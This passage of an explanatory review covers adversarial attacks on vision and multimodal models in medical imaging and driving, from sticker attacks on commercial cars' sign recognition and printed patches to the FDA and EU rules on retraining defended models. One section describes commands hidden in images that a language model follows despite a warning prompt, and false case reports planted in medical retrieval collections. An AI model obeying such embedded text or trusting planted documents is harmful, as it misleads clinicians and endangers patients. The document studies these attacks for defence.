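*SafeMed-R1* (2025) compares two versions of one medical model. The clean version learns from unaltered data by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same question against each other. The adversarial version learns from a mixture of clean and attacked samples, first by ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers and then by GRPO. The two versions therefore differ in both their data and their training stages. A third version, trained in both stages on clean data only, would show how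 much of any difference in results comes from the attacked samples.

Its robustness measure is the area under a curve of accuracy against attack strength. A model that is very accurate under weak attacks but fails under strong ones can have the same area as one that is mediocre throughout, so a hospital would need to see the curve as well.

### Models that drive

For driving, McDonald and colleagues cite *Black-box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), in which driving models crashed more often and completed fewer routes under attack. The hardened encoders discussed above could in principle be used in such models, but their results come from captioning, labelling and answering questions about ordinary photographs.

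Two differences make it uncertain whether the hardened encoders would also protect a driving model. The encoders learned to resist changes of a few brightness steps per pixel, while a poster or sticker can completely change the pixels it covers. A driving model must also judge distance and movement, but a caption can score well without capturing either, since "a car on a road" describes a vehicle at 10 m as well as one at 60 m. A direct test would put an original and a hardened encoder into the same driving model, retrain the rest identically, and count collisions on simulated routes with and without printed patterns.

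### Misleading words and documents

All of the encoder defences assume a small perturbation budget, such as 4/255. Words that an attacker adds to a scene fall far outside that budget, because black letters on a white sign differ from the background by nearly the full 255 steps. A car has to read signs and a medical model may have to read a label on a scan, so a better encoder will also pass the attacker's words to the language model more clearly.

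In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) trace this weakness to the models' ability to follow instructions. An attacker can hide a command in an image or a sound recording, and the model may treat it as if the user had typed it. The attacker doesn't need gradients because the model only has to be able to read the command.

Telling the model to ignore such text does not reliably stop the attack. McDonald and colleagues put a hostile sentence into a photograph of baseball players, altered the pixels to make the model repeat it, and added a prompt saying that text in the image must not influence the answer. The attack still worked on the original LLaVA. The warning clearly helped only Delta2-LLaVA, and only when the researchers had written the start of a correct answer for it.

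Attacks through retrieved documents bypass the image encoder. Shang and colleagues point out that medical collections often include partly checked or crowd-sourced material, which makes it easier for someone to plant a false document. If a planted case report links a harmless finding to pneumonia, the answer will be wrong even when the retriever correctly matches the report to an unaltered scan and the language model correctly summarises it.

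A hospital can reduce this risk by controlling who may add documents and recording where each one came from. It could also run the model with and without the retrieved documents, and send the scan to a radiologist if the diagnoses differ. This check would catch a planted document only when the model can reach the right diagnosis from the scan alone, and a pixel attack on the same scan could prevent that.

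## Why robustness of a model differs from robustness of a vehicle or clinic

Robust accuracy measures a model's errors on individual images. But a car's camera captures the same stop sign in many frames, and the car may need to recognise it in only one. A doctor may correct a wrong diagnosis before it affects the patient. The rest of the system can therefore make a model's error harmless, but it can also make a rare error frequent.

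### Sign attacks on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, on four car models sold in the United States. The attacks use stickers to stop a detector from finding a sign. Because the cars' software is secret, they designed the stickers against two research detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, then tried them on the cars. One car recognised only stop signs, two only 25 mph speed-limit signs, and one both, so there were five recognition functions to test. Testing six sets of stickers on each function gave 30 combinations.

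Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two worked in all three runs, and both were against the stop-sign function of C2, Wang and colleagues' label for the car that recognised both signs. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which tested whether the attacks transferred between research models.

The published rates did not reliably predict which attacks would work. RP2 was one of the two attacks that worked, although its original paper reported a transfer rate of only 18.9%. FTE had a published rate of 89.8% and had already fooled one commercial car, but it failed against all four cars tested here.

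Three runs per combination can't establish a precise success rate. An attack that works 40% of the time would fail three times in a row in about 22% of such tests, so some of the 28 failures may be attacks that sometimes work.

### Which cars the result represents

Wang and colleagues agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the four cars exactly. The cars were among the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Wang and colleagues estimate that the results represent at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023.

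That estimate is generous. It divides the sales of all five brands by the largest number of vehicles that could have had sign recognition, so it includes a brand the team didn't test and assumes that one model represents everything its brand sold. If the untested car was the Toyota, the other four brands account for only about 19%. The team also used cars it could borrow or rent, not a random sample.

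The driving conditions were narrow too. All the tests took place on an empty rooftop car park, on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph.

### How a car stores a sign

Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature they call spatial memorisation explains much of the difference from the published results. Once a car with this feature detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it passes that position.

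To test whether cars store a sign's location after detecting it, researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars responded in every run as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most.

With spatial memorisation, an attack that hides a sign has to work throughout the car's approach, because a single detection defeats it. An attack that creates a false sign has to work only once. Wang and colleagues express this with two measures:

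$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

Here d is the distance over which the car could detect the sign, divided into n segments, and fᵢ is the share of frames in segment i in which the attack works. The car travels at speed v and needs time t to detect and store a sign, so the exponent is the number of chances to detect the sign in each segment. SysHA estimates how often a hiding attack keeps the sign hidden for the whole approach, and SysAA estimates how often the car detects a false sign at least once.

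Suppose a car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign as it drives past. An attack that hides the sign with 90% probability at each chance keeps it hidden for the whole pass in 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of passes. An attack that creates a false sign with 5% probability at each chance succeeds at least once in 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of passes.

Speed matters because a slower car has more chances over the same distance. A car at 25 mph covers 30 m in about 2.7 seconds, so 20 chances means one every 0.13 seconds. Keeping that interval and distance fixed gives these results:

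| Speed | Chances to detect | Passes in which a 90% hiding attack succeeds | Passes in which a 5% false-sign attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mph | 100 | 0.003% | 99.4% |
| 25 mph | 20 | 12% | 64% |
| 50 mph | 10 | 35% | 40% |

The commercial tests used hiding attacks at 5 mph, the conditions in which spatial memorisation protects a car most. The cars might resist the same stickers less well at normal speed. Wang and colleagues did not test the cars with false signs, although their analysis suggests that these attacks are easier.

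The calculation exaggerates the effect because neighbouring frames look alike, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. If every chance in a pass had the same outcome, the hiding attack would succeed in 90% of passes and the false sign in 5%. The true figures lie between these and those in the table.

Spatial memorisation also changes how much a defence helps. With 20 independent chances per pass, lowering a hiding attack's success from 90% to 80% per chance cuts its success per pass from 12% to about 1%. Halving a false-sign attack's success from 5% to 2.5% per chance cuts its success per pass only from 64% to 40%. A modest gain in robust accuracy could therefore almost eliminate successful hiding attacks on such a car but leave false signs common.

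### Published attacks measured again

Wang and colleagues recalculated the success of the three hiding attacks, using printed stickers and research detectors. The table shows their results in per cent, averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and a range of storage times. "Known detector" means the attacker designed the sticker for the detector under test.

| Attack | Known detector, frames | Known detector, SysHA | Other detectors, frames | Other detectors, SysHA |
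|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

A hiding attack can fail because it works poorly at just one range of distances. RP2 hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 m, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m. SIB has one version that hides signs and another that creates false ones. The hiding version looked stronger when judged by frames, but the false-sign version succeeded more often under the new measures, with success rates of 87.6% against a known detector and 64.2% against others.

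SysHA also has a weakness, because it counts an attack as failed even if the car detects the stop sign too late to stop. A car at 35 mph needs more than 17 m to stop even if it brakes hard at once, so first detecting the sign 15 m away is too late. A measure of danger would have to include the distance at which the car first detects the sign.

Spatial memorisation doesn't fully explain the results either. Car C1 resisted all six sets of stickers without it, and C2, the only car the attacks fooled, had it. Different networks, training images or image processing may also have protected the cars. The tests don't show whether any of the cars used adversarial training, so the 28 failures are not evidence for or against it.

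### Digital and printed patches

A sticker can fool a car only if it still works after printing, in sunlight and through the camera. *REAP* (2023), a benchmark with more than 14,000 traffic signs, adds digital patches to real photographs and adjusts each patch for the angle and lighting of the sign. It found that an attack's success in simpler simulations did not predict its success under these more realistic conditions.

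Printing can even change which attack works best. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tests patches designed to hide cars from an overhead detector. In digital tests, strips placed around the car worked best, reducing the detector's score for the car by up to 85.51%. In physical tests, a patch on the roof worked better, cutting the score to between 20% and 34% of its normal value. Woo and Lee attribute this to the roof patch being more consistently visible. A developer who chose patches for adversarial training from the digital results alone would have concentrated on the wrong placement.

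Simulating weather did not reliably improve the patches either. Woo and Lee added it during design to make the patches work in more conditions, but it sometimes made them worse.

A printed patch can also lower a detector's score just by covering part of the object, even without an adversarial pattern. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) compared adversarial patches with plain black and white squares. They put each on a stop sign in front of a small test car and recorded the detector's confidence, from 0 to 1. The table shows the change in confidence for the largest size. The adversarial column averages the results for three patches that a generator made to resemble a peacock, a dog and a bear.

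| Distance | Confidence without a patch | White square | Black square | Adversarial patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.24 | −0.26 | −0.30 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.08 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

At the closest distance, the white square produced about three quarters of the adversarial patches' effect. The black square had a larger effect than any of the three patches at 0.60 m, as did the white square at 0.90 m. Much of the measured vulnerability therefore came from covering part of the sign. Data augmentation with covered signs might prevent it with less computation than adversarial training, though D'Urso and colleagues did not test either defence.

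An adversarial patch can lower a detector's confidence without making it miss the sign. At 0.30 m, the average confidence with a patch was still about 0.43, which is enough for a system that accepts detections above 0.25. The patches also had almost no effect at 0.90 m, so a car with spatial memorisation could store the sign before the patches began to work.

Other physical attacks have done better. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patches kept high success rates against research detectors after printing. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack that showed a physical test vehicle a series of patches on a phone screen. The vehicle's software had instructions to drive straight, but its steering followed the full sequence of patches in both environments tested. Storing road signs would not prevent this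 attack, which doesn't involve a sign. Neither test used a commercial car, but the results show that the low success rate against commercial sign recognition can't be assumed for other driving functions.

### Linking simulation to real vehicles

Physical tests are slow. Wang and colleagues needed over two hours per car to make three passes of each of 14 signs. If a car made no errors in 300 independent passes, a developer could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 1%. At the same pace, 300 passes would take more than 14 hours, during which the sunlight would change.

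Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetAdv*, describe a platform that could reduce this work by connecting the CARLA driving simulator to real vehicles. It has three layers:

1. A common interface sets up the attack, the driving model and the measurements. It offers 23 digital attacks and ten physical ones.
2. The simulator runs the scene, including the other vehicles, and responds to what the driving model does.
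3. A hardware connection passes the driving commands to a physical vehicle.

The platform lets a developer run an attack first on software alone, then with the car's hardware, and finally on a complete vehicle. It supports two driving systems (Apollo and OpenPilot), two laboratory vehicles and several commercial models. If a defence works in software but fails on the vehicle, comparing the stages can help locate the cause.

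If the simulator supplies the camera images in the last stage, the test includes real brakes and steering but not real ink, glare or lenses. A printed attack would still need a test with the car's own camera.

MetAdv also records eye movements, brain activity and each time a human driver takes over. Liu and colleagues propose comparing takeover rates to judge how robust a driving system is. A low rate could mean that the system handled the attack or that the driver missed a dangerous error. Evaluators therefore also need to look at collisions and near misses. The paper describes the platform but gives no robustness results, so it doesn't show how well simulated and physical results agree.

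### From scanner to report

A medical image also passes through several steps that a test of the model alone leaves out. The hospital may compress the file for storage, software then resizes it for the model, and a quality check may reject it. A clinician may read the image and the model's answer before signing the report.

Resizing an image can weaken an attack. If software shrinks an X-ray from 2,048 to 256 pixels on each side, each new pixel is the average of 64 old ones. If an attacker has changed each old pixel by 4/255, up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel and the new pixel typically changes by only 0.5/255. But an attacker who knows about the resizing can change all 64 pixels in the same direction, so the full 4/255 remains. Resizing also shrinks a lesion from 16 pixels across to two, which can cause a missed diagnosis without any attack.

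Compression can also discard faint detail from both the attack and the disease. The attack described earlier on medical systems that retrieve documents remained highly effective when a neural network compressed and reconstructed the scan. Neither step helps if the attacker alters the image afterwards. Hospitals therefore need to test attacks at each point where someone could change the file.

A quality check can catch a blurred or badly positioned image, but it can miss an imperceptible attack because the image still looks normal. It also rejects some good images. If it rejects 5% of them, a hospital that takes 10,000 good scans a year has to review or repeat 500.

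How many missed cancers a clinician can catch depends on how the hospital uses the model. Suppose an attack makes the model miss half of all cancers, and a clinician reading alone would miss 10%. If the clinician reads every image independently and the two make unrelated errors, only 5% of cancers are missed by both. If the clinician reads only the images the model has flagged, the hospital misses at least 50%. Having the clinician read every image is safer but produces more false alarms, because either the model or the clinician can raise one. If each wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, again with unrelated errors, together they flag 19%.

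### A malaria model on a small device

Clinics with little equipment may need a model that runs on a phone or portable microscope. Developers often shrink such models by quantisation, which stores their numbers with less precision. Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, studied a model that looks for malaria parasites in images of single blood cells. They converted it from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers and compared the two versions:

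| Measure | 32-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| File size | 110.14 MB | 27.89 MB |
| Time per image | 104.15 ms | 103.46 ms |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 15% | 68% |
| Accuracy under an attack made for another network | 82% | 81% |

Clean accuracy stayed at about 98%, and the 8-bit version handled blur and noise almost as well as the original. It took up a quarter of the original's space but ran hardly any faster on the CPU used in the tests.

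The 8-bit version looked far more robust under FGSM, but its accuracy fell to 0% under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255). Hasan and colleagues attribute the difference to gradient masking, because rounding to integers gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere. However, their published procedure computes the attacks on the 32-bit model and then tests both versions on the results. If they followed it, the rounding can't have masked the gradient, and the FGSM result needs another explanation. The 0% result would also be more worrying for clinics, because an attacker could defeat the device using only the original model.

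The 32-bit version resisted the attack made for another network, MobileNetV3, equally well, so reducing precision did not provide that resistance either. MobileNetV3 has a very different design, and an attack made for a more similar network might work better.

Hasan and colleagues also tested whether the model could recognise unsuitable images, using white blood cells, which it had not been trained to classify. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the malaria images, it accepted about 52% of the white blood cells at both precisions, which is a poor result for a quality check. They call the two versions statistically equivalent because a test found no significant difference (p = 0.0918), but that doesn't prove equivalence.

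A malaria model's accuracy on single cells is also a poor guide to how accurately it diagnoses patients. If the model wrongly flags 2% of healthy cells, a sample of 1,000 cells from a healthy person produces about 20 false alarms. One infected cell in a sample that size would be hard to tell apart from the false alarms. The clinic therefore has to decide how many flagged cells justify a malaria diagnosis, and a robustness test has to apply that threshold to each patient's sample.

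The study didn't test an adversarially trained model, so it doesn't show whether such a model keeps its robustness at lower precision. To find out, a developer would have to attack the finished 8-bit version as well as the original, preferably on the device itself.

### What a deployment test has to measure

The medical studies described so far tested defences on stored images or recordings. None followed patients to find out whether a defence led to fewer missed diagnoses or better treatment. A prospective test would run the complete system with and without the defence and compare what happens to patients. For a car, the equivalent is a comparison of its driving. Both tests need the following measures:

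| Measure | Vehicle | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the task | Collisions, or stop signs passed without stopping | Missed disease, wrong treatment |
| False alarms | Braking for something that isn't there | Unnecessary scans, biopsies or drugs |
| Delay | Distance to a hazard when the car first responds | Time until the patient has a correct report |
| Performance under attack | Printed patterns at normal speeds | Files altered where an attacker could reach them |
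| Performance under ordinary faults | Dirt, glare, a damaged sign | A new scanner, blur, poor positioning |

A defence can make a model more robust to attack and still increase harm to patients. Suppose a malaria model misses 2% of infected patients when their images are unaltered, and adversarial training raises that to 8%. Hasan and colleagues use a similar drop in accuracy as a hypothetical example. If an attack makes the original model miss every infected patient and the defended model miss half, the defence causes more missed infections than it prevents unless attackers alter the images of more than about 11% of infected patients.

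False alarms should be counted separately because a system can avoid missing hazards by reacting to everything. A car that brakes at every red object will never miss a stop sign, but it may cause a rear-end collision. The consequences of a false alarm also depend on the setting. An unnecessary second look at a blood sample may take minutes, whereas an unnecessary biopsy can injure the patient.

Delay includes more than the model's running time. D'Urso and colleagues plan to measure how much a patch changes the distance at which the car detects a stop sign, and how far from the correct place the car then stops. In a clinic, a defence that sends doubtful scans to a specialist may prevent errors but lengthen the wait for everyone. Running a model many times on noisy copies of an input also adds delay. Hasan and colleagues calculate that 100 runs of their 8-bit model would take about ten seconds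 per image, and one blood sample contains many cells.

Testers have to run attacks and ordinary faults on the same version of the system, because a defence can make it handle one better and the other worse. The attacker in the test should know about the defence, how the system resizes its inputs, and any detections it stores. The test should also include attacks during ordinary faults, such as a sticker on a dirty sign or an altered scan from a new machine, since the fault may already have brought the system close to an error.

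## Retraining a defended model under medical and vehicle rules

A new scanner or a new attack can lower the accuracy of a model that a regulator has already approved. Retraining may restore the accuracy, but the retrained model is not the one the regulator reviewed. The manufacturer has to show again that the product works, and until then hospitals or drivers keep using the less accurate version.

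### What a US manufacturer can plan in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new marketing submission for any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, later changes that follow the plan need no further submission. The plans are optional, and the FDA division reviewing the device decides which changes are suitable.

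According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan describes each change, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test it, and assesses the benefits and risks. FDA replaced that document in August 2025 with the current edition, which has the same title and keeps these three parts.

The 2024 edition gives hypothetical examples of changes that a plan covers and changes that fall outside it:

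| Device | Covered by the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that flags misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Better sensitivity after retraining; more makes of X-ray machine | Detecting a collapsed lung as well |
| Skin-lesion analysis for doctors | Phones and tablets whose cameras meet a stated minimum | A thermal camera; a version for patients |
| Alarm for unstable patients | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity kept within a set margin | Predicting instability before it starts |
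| Ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with one condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |

In the ventilator example, the plan covered the change, but the manufacturer could not follow the agreed method for deciding which answers were correct, so it had to make a new submission.

A plan could probably cover a switch to adversarial training, since the FDA lists data augmentation and loss functions among the parts of a model that retraining may change. New attacks are harder to plan for, because the FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A manufacturer could define the type of attack, the perturbation budget and the pass mark in advance and leave the exact attack open, but it is unclear whether a review division would accept this.

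### One update from failure to release

Suppose a hospital uses the feeding-tube software, which its manufacturer trained adversarially. After the hospital buys a new make of X-ray machine, the software starts to miss misplaced tubes.

Before a model can be retrained to fix a drop in accuracy, someone has to notice the drop. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance, suggests monitoring for corrupted data and for changes in patients, input data and users' behaviour. A new imaging machine affects every image it takes, so checking the software's answers should reveal the drop. An attack is much harder to spot this way. If an attacker alters 20 of 10,000 images in a month and the model gets all 20 wrong, accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points. The accuracy of a model that is normally 95% accurate varies by about that much from month to month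 by chance alone.

The manufacturer then collects images from the new machine. The FDA recommends that test images generally come from several sites that supplied no training data, and that developers have no access to these images. It also asks how the manufacturer will prevent someone from maliciously adding or deleting data. If the manufacturer reuses a test set for several updates, developers gradually learn what is in it, so the plan should explain how the manufacturer will limit this.

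Fine-tuning on clean images from the new machine is the repair that needs the least compute, but it could weaken the defence because it no longer discourages nonrobust features. Repeating the adversarial training avoids that problem, but with the TRADES recipe described earlier it takes about nine times as much compute as ordinary training.

Next come regression tests, which check that the update hasn't damaged anything that worked before. For this software, they could include:

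| Test images | What a poor result would mean |
|---|---|
| Clean images from the old machines | The update harms hospitals that had no problem |
| Clean images from the new machine | The original fault remains |
| Blurred, noisy or badly positioned images | The model handles ordinary faults less well |
| Images attacked using the retrained model | The defence has weakened |
| Attacked images stored from the previous version | An attack that someone may already have still works |

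A good result on the stored images alone would be weak evidence, for the same reason as in the driving studies that reused their attacks.

The FDA recommends comparing the new version with both the original device and the most recent version. This prevents small losses from adding up unnoticed. If each update may lose up to 2 points of sensitivity relative to the one before, five updates that lose 1 point each would all pass, for a total loss of 5 points. The third update would fail if the same limit also applied to the loss relative to the original device.

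The pass marks also determine whether a defence can be added or removed. In Mouton and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by between 2 and 12 points. A plan that allows a loss of only 2 points on clean images could therefore rule out adding adversarial training, even if it stopped most attacks. Under the same plan, an update that removed an existing defence would pass as long as clean accuracy held up. To avoid both outcomes, a manufacturer would need separate pass marks for clean and robust accuracy. Similarly, the FDA already asks how a manufacturer will check that improving either sensitivity or specificity doesn't cause an unacceptable loss in the other.

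Small losses are also hard to measure. With 300 misplaced tubes in the test set and a sensitivity of 90%, the 95% confidence interval is about 3.4 points either way. Narrowing it to 1 point takes about 3,500 misplaced tubes, so if 3% of X-rays show one, the manufacturer would need roughly 115,000 X-rays. Testing both versions on the same images reduces the number needed, but it is still hard to collect enough examples of rare findings.

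If the update passes and the manufacturer has followed the plan, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again and keeps the evidence in its own quality records. If the update fails, the FDA expects the manufacturer to record the failure and not release the update. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Releasing a significant change that departs from the plan would generally make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA could seize the device or go to court.

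With the release, the manufacturer updates the labelling and tells users how performance has changed. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will track adverse events for each version and whether it has criteria for returning to an earlier one. Returning a defended model to an earlier version brings back the weakness that prompted the update, and by then attackers may know about it.

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes in its summary of the current edition that a plan must also specify whether updates are automatic or manual and whether every site gets the same one. Site-specific updates suit a problem caused by one hospital's scanner, but developers must then generate a separate set of attacks for each version.

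### Whether the FDA names adversarial inputs

The 2024 guidance on change plans refers to robustness against changing clinical conditions, and to tampering with training and test data, but does not mention adversarial examples.

The FDA's draft of January 2025 is more explicit. It lists "model evasion", its term for attacks with adversarial examples, among the cybersecurity risks of AI devices. It suggests controlling this risk with adversarial training and strict checks that inputs match expected patterns. It also warns manufacturers that adversarial training can reduce accuracy, and tells them to explain how they manage the trade-off.

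The tests the draft recommends as a minimum are less suited to this risk. Fuzz testing feeds malformed inputs to the software to see whether it fails, and penetration testing looks for ways to break into the system. An X-ray with an imperceptible perturbation is a valid file, so it would pass the input checks. Fuzz testing is also unlikely to produce one, for the same reason that random noise doesn't replace PGD. A manufacturer could complete both tests without measuring robust accuracy. But the draft also asks for cybersecurity testing appropriate to the model's risks, so an FDA reviewer could still request an attack such as AutoAttack.

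The draft separately recommends testing, where the risk justifies it, how well a model handles foreseeable changes in its inputs, and comparing results across makes of imaging equipment. These recommendations address the new X-ray machine more directly than the cybersecurity section addresses an attack.

None of these recommendations is binding. FDA guidance uses "should" for advice, and manufacturers may choose another way to meet the law. The 2025 document is also labelled "Not for Implementation", and Blue Goat Cyber, a medical-device security company, still describes it as a draft. The binding requirements are in section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which sets cybersecurity duties for devices that meet its definition of a "cyber device". Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* lists integrity, availability and secure updates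 among the security objectives for these devices. A manufacturer can meet these objectives without adversarial training.

### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the measures for this can include backup systems. Where appropriate, they must also have measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err, which the article names as adversarial examples.

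Article 15's requirements apply to the result, and it doesn't specify a perturbation budget, attack, minimum robust accuracy or training method. A hospital product could therefore combine a modest gain from adversarial training with tight control over who can alter image files, if this is appropriate to its risks.

Under the Act, retraining that substantially modifies a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, in which the provider shows that the system meets the rules. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This exemption resembles the FDA's change plan.

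A medical device counts as high-risk under the AI Act's 2024 text if AI is the device itself or a safety component of it, and an outside body must assess the device. The 2026 Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The duties apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to the high-risk uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as triaging emergency patients.

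In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to the part of the Act that already covers vehicles, where Article 15 does not apply directly. A manufacturer planning for 2028 has to check which part of the Act covers its device, as well as the date. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security.

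### Vehicles and type approval

An approval authority has to certify a vehicle type before the carmaker can sell it in the EU. The AI Act leaves vehicles under this system and only requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components. Article 15 therefore does not apply directly to a camera model in a car, even when the model is as critical to safety as a diagnosis model.

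UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, is binding in the EU and has applied to all new vehicles there since July 2024. A carmaker needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity from development through the period after sale. It must assess the risks to each vehicle type, reduce them, test the measures and monitor for new attacks. The regulation leaves the choice of training method to the carmaker.

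It is debatable whether the regulation covers a sticker on a stop sign. It defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker doesn't interfere with any of these. An attack that alters the camera feed inside the car fits the definition much better. A cautious carmaker would include both in its risk assessment.

UN Regulation 156 on software updates matters just as much for a retrained model. The carmaker must assess whether an update affects any system the authority has approved. If it does, the carmaker must return to the authority before releasing the update, and the authority may extend the existing approval or require a new one. Retraining a sign detector to resist a new sticker attack could change how an approved speed-assistance function behaves, even if the carmaker intended only a security fix.

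ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, from requirements and training data to testing and monitoring after release. The specification is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. Following it can help a carmaker argue that its process was sound, but does not replace type approval.

In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote planned for June. New UN regulations enter into force at least six months after notification, so a text adopted in June could not apply before the end of 2026. The draft relies on a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe) and on audits, tests and monitoring on the road. Under such a rule, a carmaker could use robust accuracy as evidence, but it would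 have to connect the figure to how the vehicle behaves.

### What manufacturers disclose

The FDA publishes a summary for most devices it authorises. Its draft guidance recommends that this summary include the type of model, the size and source of the datasets, patient demographics, the statistical confidence of the results, and how the manufacturer will update the model. For a device with a change plan, the FDA recommends adding the planned changes, the test methods and the performance that an update must reach. Neither list includes accuracy under attack, and manufacturers may leave out trade secrets, so a manufacturer may have run an adversarial test that the summary doesn't mention.

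Published results can also go out of date, because an update under a change plan needs no new submission and the summary may still describe the original model several versions later. The labelling should describe the current version, so it is the better place for a robustness result. A useful entry would have to give the software version, the attack, the perturbation budget and the image size.

Developers of self-driving cars publish a different kind of evidence, such as the crash rates that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports alongside estimates for human drivers. But if few people have tried to attack the cars, a low crash rate is weak evidence of how they would respond to a printed pattern. Outsiders can test a car, as Wang and colleagues did with four commercial car models, but they have to repeat the test whenever a software update changes the machine-learning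 model.
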